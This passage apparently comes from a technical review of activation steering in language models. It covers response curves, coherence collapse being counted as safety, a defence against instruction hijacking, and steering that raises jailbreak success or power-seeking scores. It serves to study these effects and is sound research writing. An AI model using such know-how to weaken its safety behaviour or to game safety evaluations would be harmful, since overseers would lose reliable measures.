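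Without steering, the model asked the user for help an average of 1.04 times per task and made 0.30 "proactive" calls, meaning calls to any other tool. It called no tool in 38% of tasks. Yap uses this share as a rough measure of incoherence, although a model can give a sensible answer without calling a tool. The table shows how two of the vectors changed these numbers when Yap applied them to every token.

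| Strength | Autonomy vector: proactive calls per task | Autonomy vector: tasks with no tool call | Tool-use vector: proactive calls per task | Tool-use vector: tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The autonomy curve has a single peak followed by a cliff. Proactive calls increased sevenfold by a strength of 2 and held nearly steady at 3, but at 5 the model called no tools in any task. Yap tested nothing between 3 and 5, so the cliff could be anywhere in that range. The deference vector had a narrower peak, with useful results at 2 and complete collapse at 3. When Yap added the autonomy vector only to the tokens the model generated, and not to the prompt, strengths of 1 and 2 had no detectable effect.

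The persistence and risk vectors suppressed requests for help without replacing them with proactive calls. Even at the risk vector's best setting, proactive calls were unchanged on average, and the model called no tool in 70% of tasks. This would look like success on a poorly chosen measure, such as Yap's autonomy score, which is 1 whenever the model never asks the user for help, even if it does nothing. At a strength of 2, the persistence and risk vectors each raised that score by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy vector. In the refusal example, the equivalent mistake would be to count every answer that contains no malware as a refusal.

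With the tool-use vector, the share of tasks without a tool call rose from 38% at strength 0 to 52% at 1 and 58% at 2, then fell to 26% at 3. If a developer accepted at most 40%, strengths 0 and 3 would pass and 1 and 2 would fail. The safe strengths would then lie in separate ranges, and a search that stopped at the first failure would miss the upper one. Strength 3 is not obviously desirable, though, since 88% of the calls at that strength were web searches.

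The shape of a response curve depends partly on the measure used. In the same runs, the average number of proactive calls rose at every step instead of reversing, because the model called tools in fewer tasks at intermediate strengths but made more calls in each. Tasks with at least one call averaged 2.2 calls without steering, then 3.1, 4.3 and 5.8 at successive strengths. The standardised effect on proactive calls peaked at a strength of 2, because results at 3 varied so much from task to task.

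Fifty tasks are enough to support the recovery at 3, but barely enough to support the decline before it. If we treat the runs as independent, the recovery (a drop from 29 to 13 tasks without a tool call) has a p-value of about 0.001, and the decline (a rise from 19 to 29) has a p-value of about 0.045. The evidence for the decline is weak because Yap compared 35 steered conditions.

Yap also concludes that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its length, because the autonomy vector still worked at a strength of 3 and the deference vector did not. But the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so its length could explain the difference. Two other results from the study are better evidence. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector added a push of length 72, and the model still called tools in 74% of tasks. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector added a push of only 53, one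 layer later, and the model called no tools.

### Telling a new behaviour from breakdown

When a curve falls, the model may have switched to a different behaviour or broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose a protocol for distinguishing the two. They test a single feature, several features added together, and random directions that distort the activations to the same degree, each at several steering strengths.

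Reading along the row for a single feature, they classify its response as monotonic, as a mode switch or as breakdown. A mode switch is a change of behaviour that leaves the text coherent. Under the rule they fixed in advance, some strength must satisfy three conditions:

- The rate of the original behaviour is at least 30 percentage points below its peak.
- Fewer than 10% of the outputs are degenerate, meaning nearly empty or stuck on one word or character.
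- The text is not too improbable to the unsteered model, with an average negative log-probability per token less than twice the usual value.

The researchers' clearest mode switch came from Gemma 2 2B. They steered against a feature that was most active when the model disclaimed human qualities, as in "as an AI, I don't have feelings". At a coefficient of −200, a relative strength of about 0.26, the share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The replacement was partial, because 61.1% of the answers combined the new voice with the old disclaimer. The text stayed intact. Vocabulary was almost as varied as before, and 88.9% of the answers had no repeated phrases and a normal range of words.

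A similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B gave a more doubtful result. At a coefficient of +500, disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. The standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the 96 answers, but only 12 passed a stricter test for repetition and variety, compared with 89 without steering. The change also failed to meet the criterion set in advance for a mode switch. With another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the output clearly broke down. At +1000, philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4% of answers, but 88.9% of the answers were loops or jumbled words.

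Pushes of about the same size can do different kinds of damage. To test whether damage comes from the size of the push alone, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the random directions to the features by how much the push lengthened the activations and how far it turned them. In Qwen, suppressing three features together produced recipes that kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, against 6 of 2,400 with the matched random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, although it caused ordinary degeneration more often.

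However, steering Qwen in random directions reduced the variety of its vocabulary by about a third, so a developer who compares a refusal vector with a random one should compare both with the unsteered model. If both vectors reduce refusals equally, general disruption is the likelier explanation.

It is still unclear from the grid how common mode switches are. The researchers applied their rule to 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent switches, but the model's text had usually already degenerated at the strengths where its style changed. More switches might appear in a model that stays coherent over a wider range of strengths.

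### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note published by John Hewitt of Columbia University in November 2026, describes a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt set out to break the rule that adding more of a direction produces more of the same behaviour.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a trained model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Hewitt takes two of the hypothesis's claims from a 2024 statement by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means that a larger vector along a direction represents a stronger presence of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. "Composition as addition" means that the sum of two directions represents both concepts together.

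Hewitt trained his vector by gradient descent rather than averaging activations. Gradient descent adjusts the vector's entries step by step until the model becomes more likely to write the desired responses. A penalty limited how far the model's predictions could otherwise change. He sought one direction, v, and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding α₁v steers for the first task alone, α₂v for the second alone, and so on. One task was to answer in a negative tone, for instance when writing about a weekly visit to the corner shop. With this vector, the model performs different tasks at different strengths, so raising the strength beyond the value for negativity does not simply make the text more negative.

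This single counterexample refutes intensity as scaling as a claim about all directions. It does not show how many directions behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some may be truly linear. His argument is about what safety researchers can rely on. In a second experiment, which challenges composition as addition in the same way, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. A developer who adds an honesty vector to a refusal vector would therefore have to test the combination, even after testing each vector separately.

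### The objection that such vectors are unnatural

One could object that gradient descent has exploited a quirk of the network, so that Hewitt's vector corresponds to nothing, whereas vectors made from averages or sparse autoencoders correspond to concepts the model uses. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural. He argues that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites critics to define naturalness formally in a way that excludes his examples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

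The reply is stronger on the theory than on the practical question. Better performance does not show that an ordinary optimised vector will change tasks as its strength varies, because Hewitt optimised his vector to do that. But optimising a vector at one strength does not control its effect at others, so a developer who trains a refusal vector at α = 1 cannot be sure what it will do at 0.5 or 2, whether or not it counts as natural. Yap used vectors that nobody had optimised to be irregular, as did Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, and these also changed the model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

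In the reweighting theory, a single vector can favour different words in turn as the steering strength changes, even though the model is simple enough to solve by hand. A change of behaviour with strength therefore does not always require unusual processing inside the network.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts contained the sparse-autoencoder features with the same names. In Gemma 2 2B, with four steering methods at five layers, the matching features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. A vector may therefore change a behaviour without containing the feature that shares its name. The features could also be mislabelled, since the self-disclaimer features in the steering-grid study had effects that could not be predicted from their labels.

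*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) attributes differences in how prompts respond to steering to sensitive and insensitive sectors around a concept's central axis. An average over many prompts may therefore hide how each one responds. If half the prompts switch to refusal at a strength of 1 and the other half at 3, the average refusal curve rises in two steps, although each prompt switches only once.

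Some evidence still supports treating responses as linear. Bigelow and colleagues' equation accurately predicted average responses at untested strengths within a limited range, and Hewitt himself calls linearity an interesting approximation in some contexts. If a refusal vector's measured curve is smooth, a developer can reasonably estimate the response between two neighbouring tested strengths. The developer has much less reason to trust an estimate beyond the highest strength tested, or across a gap as wide as the one in which Yap's autonomy vector collapsed.

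## Loss of coherence at high strength

Coherence is the degree to which an output is readable, relevant and complete, as scored by a stated test. The test matters because researchers use the word differently. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate from 0 to 100 whether each answer made sense as a reply to its question. A score of 0 means invalid text, 50 means a partly coherent but confused or rambling answer, and 100 means an answer that appears to reflect an understanding of the question and contains no obvious confusion. Answers that score above 50 pass. The judge in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also scores from 0 to 100, but only for fluency, structure and grammar. A well-written paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, given in reply to a question about tax, should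 fail the first test but could pass the second.

Neither test measures safety. A clear refusal and fluent malware instructions can both score close to 100, so the developer in the refusal example needs both a coherence score and a safety score for every answer.

### What each measure misses

A judge model can assess meaning, which mechanical tests cannot do, but averaging its scores can hide many incoherent answers. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) rates coherence from 1 to 5 and keeps only settings with a mean above 2.5. This rule would accept a setting at which 60% of answers are incoherent and score 1, if the other 40% score 5, because the mean is 2.6. A limit on the share of incoherent answers, such as the 10% in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), avoids this problem.

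Judges can also overlook repetition that builds up over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talk to each other. One played an assistant that had a failure to hide and was steered towards honesty. The other played a user who asked about a different part of the failure in each of five turns. Under fixed-strength steering, the assistant's coherence scores stayed close to those of an honest, unsteered model, but it repeated itself more than it did under either of the two methods that steer only when an activation falls below a threshold.

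The study measured repetition by the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both shares rise in any long conversation, so they are hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline. In a second set of conversations, ten turns each and about compassion, the fixed push also lowered the judge's coherence scores.

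Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and researchers usually compute it with the unsteered model. High perplexity is a good indicator of jumbled words, but some intended changes also raise it, just as they raise the loss on ordinary text. Text that loops may still have low perplexity, because once a sentence has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict.

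*Look Before You Steer* discards an answer if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148). At layer 20, this filter removed about 24% of the results. But an answer that repeats "I can help you with that" a hundred times may pass all three checks, because it is long, has no token twice in a row and is predictable.

A check for repeated phrases would catch that loop. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as collapsed if any five-token sequence occurs more than twice. This rule misses empty answers and may flag a sound answer that uses a stock phrase three times.

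Output length is easy to measure, but both minimum and maximum limits need care. A five-token minimum catches empty output but also rejects a blunt refusal such as "I cannot." Average length is a worse check, because an empty answer and one that runs on for 2,000 tokens average 1,000, which looks normal.

Termination failure, in the simplest sense, means that the model reaches the limit on output length without stopping. It is a clear sign of runaway text, although a low limit will also cut off long, sound answers. A check for termination failure misses empty answers and short nonsense, because both end before the limit. A developer therefore needs at least one check each for empty output, loops, termination and meaning.

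### Collapse counted as safety

A safety test that measures only whether an answer would help someone do damage will score incoherent text as safe, even an answer made up of four repeated formatting tags, because such text is no use to anyone trying to do harm.

Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B in a direction that made it comply with harmful requests, and tested it on 313 such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. All 313 outputs passed the coherence test at a steering strength of α = 1, but only 63 passed at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. The number of outputs that were both coherent and harmful rose from 1 at α = 1 to 117 at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and 0 at α = 5.

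If every remaining output is counted as safe, the apparent safety rate is 99.7% (312 of 313) at α = 1, 62.6% at α = 2.5, 87.2% at α = 3 and 100% at α = 5. By this rate alone, the strongest setting is the safest of the four, but 309 of its 313 outputs failed the coherence test. One output at α = 5 began with a line-break tag and two markers that end a text or a turn. Cao and colleagues warn against reading such outputs as refusals.

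Excluding the broken outputs is also misleading. At α = 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were harmful, a rate of 63.5%, compared with 12.8% of all outputs. At α = 5, none of the four coherent answers was harmful. This result provides no information about the 309 missing answers, and even for coherent answers it is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 60%. The requests that still get a coherent answer at high strength may also be unusual, so the rate among them may not apply to the rest.

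At α = 3, the chance that one of these requests produces usable harm is 12.8%, which is the figure that matters to a potential victim. Among coherent answers alone, the rate is 63.5%. The model answered only a fifth of the requests coherently, which can't be seen from either percentage alone, so the failure rate has to be reported beside them.

Safety classifiers can also mistake incoherent text for harmful content. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steers models towards harmful answers and warns that automated safety models may count degenerate text as a success. Its examples include repeated phrases, strings of punctuation and formatting that continues without content. A safety classifier could therefore label the same broken output as safe or harmful, depending on its training and instructions, and neither label would be informative.

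Researchers do not always check whether steered text remains coherent. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one 2025 evaluation of steering covered 17 safety datasets without testing for coherence. Its scores may still be right, but a reader cannot tell how much of any improvement came from better behaviour rather than from incoherent text.

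### Attacks that failed because the text did

Zeng and colleagues found the same problem in a defence against hijacking. Hijacking means getting a model to prioritise instructions from a user or a document over the developer's conflicting instructions in the system prompt.

Their method scales the values that a model stores for each prompt token and reuses as it generates text. It multiplies the stored values for the developer's instruction by 1 + γ₊ and those for the conflicting instruction by 1 − γ₋. The defaults, γ₊ = 2.5 and γ₋ = 0.75, make the first set 3.5 times as large and shrink the second to a quarter of its size. These two parameters set the strength of the intervention, as α does for a steering vector.

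Zeng and colleagues then varied γ₊ from 0.5 to 3 and γ₋ from 0.25 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B. Rule-following improved with a stronger boost and was best near the default. The score for resisting hijacking changed less regularly. At extreme settings it could rise artificially, because the text became degenerate and the attacks failed even though the model was not following the system prompt. The average over all tasks stayed fairly flat across the sweep, so they recommend inspecting each category separately.

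They measured collapse directly on another benchmark, using the method at its default strength. They compared editing every attention head (a part of a layer that reads from earlier tokens) with editing only the heads that give the conflicting instruction too much weight. Editing every head raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points across four test conditions, but also raised the collapse rate from 0.02% to 0.29%. Even if the scoring had counted every collapsed output as a success, the extra collapses could explain only about 0.3 points of the gain. Collapse therefore distorted these accuracy scores very little, unlike the hijacking scores at extreme settings. However, a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen to edit every head, without seeing that this made collapse 14 times as frequent.

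### Compressed models and a one-sided cliff

The most detailed measurements of collapse come from *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026), which tested whether steering still works when a model's weights are stored at reduced precision, as many developers do to save memory. The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2), each at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Bhandari and Wade ran the experiment five times for each combination of model and precision, with new examples for building the vector and new test prompts each time, for a total of 60 runs.

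One of Bhandari and Wade's targets was the length of a model's written reasoning. They built the vector from pairs of wordy and terse answers to the same prompts, so a positive α should lengthen the reasoning and a negative α should shorten it. They measured length in tokens, so they needed no judge. They defined a termination failure as an output that reached the 2,048-token limit without ending or triggered a repetition detector. This definition does not literally cover empty answers, which end immediately, but their results count those as failures too.

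Outputs lengthened gradually at first. In Qwen, the median length rose from 203 tokens without steering to 258 at α = 40. Beyond the range in which nearly all outputs ended properly, median lengths rose sharply, reaching 725 tokens at α = 60 in one 4-bit Qwen run and 643 at α = 5 in one 8-bit Mistral run. At still higher strengths, every output failed.

Steering for shorter answers had no comparable gradual range. The largest reduction in length before collapse was about 30% in Llama, 27% in Mistral, 15% in Qwen and 12% in Gemma. At the next strength tested, the models began to end their answers before writing anything. A developer could not have halved answer length in any of the four models at any strength tested.

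| Model | Strengths with almost no failures | Average activation norm | Upper end as relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −40 to 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |

The upper ends of these ranges differ by a factor of 50 in raw units. Bhandari and Wade scaled every vector to length one, so dividing α by the activation norm gives the relative strength in the last column, where the upper ends differ by a factor of less than six. Most of the difference between the models therefore comes from the scale of their activations. The remaining difference still matters, because a relative strength of 0.5 was safe in Gemma but more than three times the safe limit in Qwen.

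Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4 made little difference to the shape of the curves or the strengths at which the models collapsed. The steering vectors were also nearly unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the 16-bit versions of at least 0.989 at 8 bits and at least 0.945 at 4 bits.

Compression damaged one model, Mistral, even without steering. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 36.5% at 4 bits. The study gives good reason to expect the same kind of sharp drop in coherence at high steering strength in a compressed model, but a developer should measure the unsteered compressed model first. The study covers only one family of compression methods, which leave the activations at higher precision.

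### Why the survivors mislead

Bhandari and Wade reasonably excluded failed outputs from the medians above, since a looping answer has no meaningful length. But when the model is steered towards longer answers, this exclusion mostly removes the longest ones, and the median can look normal even when few answers remain. For example, if six of ten answers run to the limit and the other four end after 230, 240, 260 and 270 tokens, the reported median is 250. A setting where all ten answers end normally could have the same median.

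The researchers wanted to compare how much damage steering did at equal effect. Their main method was to find the median length furthest from the unsteered value, set a target partway towards it, and find the α that reached the target. This method failed when no responses survived, because they recorded the median length as zero, and that zero could be taken as the furthest length.

In an example with numbers close to Qwen's, the unsteered length is 200 tokens, the longest useful median is 260, and the collapsed setting counts as 0. The halfway level is measured between 200 and the value furthest from it, which is 0, so it becomes 100 tokens even though the steering is supposed to lengthen the answers. The curve crosses 100 only on the interpolated line between the last working strength and the first at which everything failed.

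Every halfway point in the study fell on such a steep drop. Where the neighbouring strengths had failure rates below 5%, steering appeared to reduce accuracy in mathematics by 8 percentage points on average. Where at least one had a failure rate of 30% or more, the apparent reduction was 53 points. Most of that larger reduction reflects collapse rather than the effect of longer answers.

To correct the estimates, Bhandari and Wade excluded every strength with a failure rate above 10% before looking for the extreme value. They added this rule after collecting the data and describe the resulting estimates as exploratory. The corrected estimates were small for three of the models, but Llama's remained high and unstable.

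They advise monitoring the failure rate, because it rises where coherence collapses, while the median of the responses that did not fail may look normal. But estimating that rate well takes more prompts than they used. With about ten prompts at each strength, one failure is already 10%, and zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Pooling the five repetitions gives about 50 prompts and lowers that limit to 7%, which is still high for a product that answers thousands of requests a day.

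### What multiple-choice tests cannot detect

Many steering studies check for damage with multiple-choice questions, because these take little compute and have definite answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, for example, compares the probabilities of the answer options on 2,000 MMLU questions, without generating any text. Such a test uses only one prediction per question, so it cannot detect errors that build up over hundreds of tokens in a written answer.

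Bhandari and Wade's method steers the last token position at each step, so it steers a written answer once per token but a multiple-choice question only once in total. When they tested it on MMLU, accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of strengths. When they steered every position of the prompt instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. The flat result was therefore not evidence that the intervention was harmless, because the test had barely applied it.

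They switched to GSM8K, had the models write out their reasoning, and marked an answer wrong if it did not end or could not be read. With this scoring, a correct answer in an unexpected format looks like damage. Their first program for reading the answers marked some correct ones wrong for this reason, and fixing it changed the scores of 1,644 answers.

Raj's method for choosing operating points has the same gap. Raj limited the strength using three capability tests: MMLU, a set of science questions, and a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. None of these requires the model to write. Settings that passed all three could still damage abilities the tests did not cover, and their effects on behaviour carried over unevenly to written answers.

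*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) likewise treats multiple choice as unrepresentative of real use, where steering has to hold over a whole response. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths degraded written text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. They also found that MMLU scores fell by only a couple of percentage points, but this was at strengths of −1 and +1, so the two results differ partly because the steering was weaker. Bhandari and Wade's comparison is better evidence because they changed only where the steering was applied.

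A developer could still reasonably use multiple-choice tests, which take fewer resources to run than written ones, to choose between steering methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared ways of building a steering vector at strengths of −1 and +1, and the difference of averages performed best on most datasets in both kinds of test. Because the comparison used only one modest strength in each direction, it doesn't show the strength at which written answers start to break down.

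### Scoring the outcomes separately

The developer in the refusal example can avoid most of these errors by checking coherence before safety. Mechanical checks identify empty, looping or unfinished outputs, and a judge then decides whether the rest make sense as replies. Only outputs that pass go on to the safety judge, but the total still includes every output. The checks must let short refusals through. The developer should also score harmless requests in a separate table, where a coherent refusal counts as an over-refusal.

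The table below applies this scheme to the counts from Cao and colleagues. "Safe" means only that the judge did not label the answer harmful. Each column of counts adds up to 313.

| Outcome | Test | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | Coherence above 50, not judged harmful | 312 (99.7%) | 23 (7.3%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| Unsafe and coherent | Coherence above 50, judged harmful | 1 (0.3%) | 40 (12.8%) | 0 (0%) |
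| Incoherent | Coherence of 50 or below, whatever the safety score | 0 (0%) | 250 (79.9%) | 309 (98.7%) |

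## Side effects on other safety behaviours and on capability

Steering can make a model less safe in other ways even when its text stays coherent and it shows the intended behaviour. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B with a vector that shortens its answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became easier to jailbreak, that is, to get past its safety training with a specially written prompt. The attack success rate, averaged over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, rose from 24.5% to about 32.5%. The change varied widely between attacks. Of two automated attacks, AutoDAN's success rate rose by 26.1 percentage points and GCG's fell by 20.9 points.

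### Overlapping directions

Steering one behaviour can change another because their directions in activation space are rarely exactly perpendicular. Suppose a vector for brevity has length 20 and a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction. This is a considerable overlap, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Adding the vector at a steering strength of α = 1 also moves the activation 6 units against the refusal direction, and at α = 2 the shift is 12 units. This unintended shift grows in proportion to the intended one, so a lower strength weakens both.

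A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of the safety a model loses when steered. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which the cosine between the two predicted the size of this loss. When they steered Qwen2.5 7B towards power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), attacks succeeded 35.0% of the time on average, compared with 24.5% without steering. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 33.6%. One likely reason is that refusal depends on several directions.

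### Efficacy and specificity

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish efficacy, which is whether steering changes the target behaviour, from specificity, which is whether it changes only that behaviour. They divide specificity into three parts:

- General specificity means that the text stays fluent and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay as they were.
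- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also hold when the inputs change, for example under a jailbreak.

The sparse-autoencoder feature that added more mistaken refusals than correct ones had efficacy but poor control specificity.

Goyal and Daumé III tested whether steering could reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful, while models still refused harmful requests. They designed or adapted five steering methods to preserve proper refusals and compared them on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the methods that add a vector, they tried strengths from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

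They tested robust specificity by putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table gives their results for the difference-of-averages vector. Safety here is 100% minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
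| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All five methods reduced safety under jailbreaks in all four models, by between 5 and 30 points. In Gemma, it fell by 16 points, while results on the ordinary safety check improved slightly.

Goyal and Daumé III looked for the cause in Qwen's activations. They found that the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to those for harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests may also make it comply with the disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the evidence is a two-dimensional projection of activations with thousands of dimensions.

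Their rule for choosing the strength could not have prevented the loss, because the validation prompts contained no jailbreaks. A developer can add some, but Goyal and Daumé III warn that a strength tuned on known attacks may not work against new ones.

### Entanglement across seven areas of behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, call unintended changes of this kind entanglement and measure them more widely. Their 17 datasets cover harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In separate experiments, they made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to hallucinate, or less biased. They then measured the change on every dataset outside the target area:

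entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If scores on three datasets change by +2, −2 and −10 points, the entanglement is √((4 + 4 + 100) / 3) = 6 points. Squaring gives larger changes more weight and removes the sign, so a gain in honesty counts as much as an equal loss. Ignoring the sign suits political views, where the researchers treat neither direction as better, but a developer also needs to see the signed changes.

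Social behaviours and moral and political judgement shifted most, whichever area the researchers steered. The social behaviours included flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, and the worst loss among them was 76%. Average entanglement in the most affected area exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%, but both reasoning tests were multiple choice, so they could miss damage to longer answers.

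The side effects varied unpredictably between models. Steering towards answering harmful requests made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgements, but hardly changed Qwen in either respect. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer therefore cannot assume that a vector harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

None of the 17 datasets tests coherence, but incoherent text can't explain the large losses on social behaviours. Those scores count answers that don't show a bad behaviour, so incoherent text would have raised them.

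Siu and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard. By default, they discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as shown by a KL divergence above 0.1. (KL divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart. The paper says that settings *below* 0.1 were discarded, presumably by mistake.) Without this filter, steering towards harmfulness or away from hallucination worked at least as well, but entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering only selected inputs also reduced entanglement in most cases.

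To compare methods, they divide effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio is a poor guide to choosing a setting, because it can be high when both numbers are small. One method scored 8.70 for reducing bias in Qwen, although no bias intervention had an effectiveness above 20%. A negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse, since entanglement cannot be negative, but they interpret it as meaning that side effects outweigh the benefit.

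### Removing the part that weakens safety

If the harmful part of a steering vector is separate from the useful part, a developer could remove it and keep the effect. Li and Kasneci search for a single direction r̂, of length one, whose removal does this:

v* = v − (r̂·v)r̂

They then rescale v* to the original length of v, so that the correction does not simply weaken the steering. The search adjusts r̂ until the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin its answers to harmful requests with words of refusal. It must do this without increasing refusal of harmless requests, and must keep the intended effect within a tolerance, ε.

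The effect tolerance caps the KL divergence between the model steered with v* and the model steered with v. Li and Kasneci average this divergence over 16 tokens on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. A tolerance of zero would require both models to make the same predictions for those tokens. Raising it allows more of the intended effect to be traded for safety during the search.

Both limits are necessary. When the researchers removed them for the corrigibility vector in Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell by only another 2.3 points, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. The corrigibility score fell well below its unsteered level because the model refused to answer most questions.

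With both limits in place and α = 1, the method removed most or all of the increase in attack success caused by steering. The original vectors raised average attack success in Qwen2.5 14B from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 7.5%. In Llama, the three figures were 1.5%, 12.5% and 2.3%. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack not in its training data.

Li and Kasneci varied the tolerance for the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 14B. The changes below are relative to the unsteered model. A judge model scored power-seeking from 0 to 10.

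| Vector | Change in attack success (points) | Change in power-seeking score | Share of original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +9.85 | +1.64 | 100% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 | 93% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 | 60% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 | 40% |

The strictest tolerance reduced attack success by 12.59 points and removed 7% of the effect. Relaxing it to 0.01 reduced attack success by only 1.26 points more and removed over half the effect. For this vector, nearly all of the harm to safety could therefore be separated from the behaviour. Li and Kasneci do not state which strength or attacks they used for this comparison. Their fuller results for the same vector at α = 1 average +12.8 points, so the rows are easier to compare with one another than with other results.

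### Strength after the correction

A developer could also reduce the harm to safety by lowering the strength, without correcting the vector. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 14B, halving α from 1 to 0.5 cut the average rise in attack success from 12.8 to 5.2 points. Correcting the vector was better for safety than halving the strength. At α = 1, the corrected vector from the main experiments (tolerance 0.003) brought attack success 3.5 points below the unsteered level.

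In the corrigibility results for Llama, attack success still depends on steering strength after the correction. The figures are changes in attack success, in points, averaged over plain requests and the six kinds of jailbreak.

| Strength α | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 | +21.3 | +1.5 |
| 1.5 | +42.3 | +7.4 |

If a developer accepts a rise in attack success of at most 5 points, the original vector is acceptable at strength 0.5 but not at 1, and the corrected vector is acceptable at 1 but not at 1.5. The correction therefore raises the safe limit on strength but does not remove it. Averages also understate the risk from individual attacks, one of which still succeeded 12.5 points more often with the corrected vector at 1.5 than without steering. Li and Kasneci report that no remaining increase exceeds 5 points, but this holds only after averaging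 over the three traits.

The correction also adds a second parameter, the tolerance, which interacts with the steering strength α. Li and Kasneci enforced the tolerance for Qwen2.5 14B at strengths of ±0.25. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so a limit of 0.001 at 0.25 would correspond to about 0.016 at α = 1. Like a raw coefficient, a tolerance is hard to interpret alone, and readers also need the strength at which it was enforced. A loose tolerance also weakens the behaviour, and raising α to recover it may bring back some of the safety side effects. The developer should therefore sweep the strength again with the corrected vector after choosing a tolerance.

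### Losses of knowledge and reasoning

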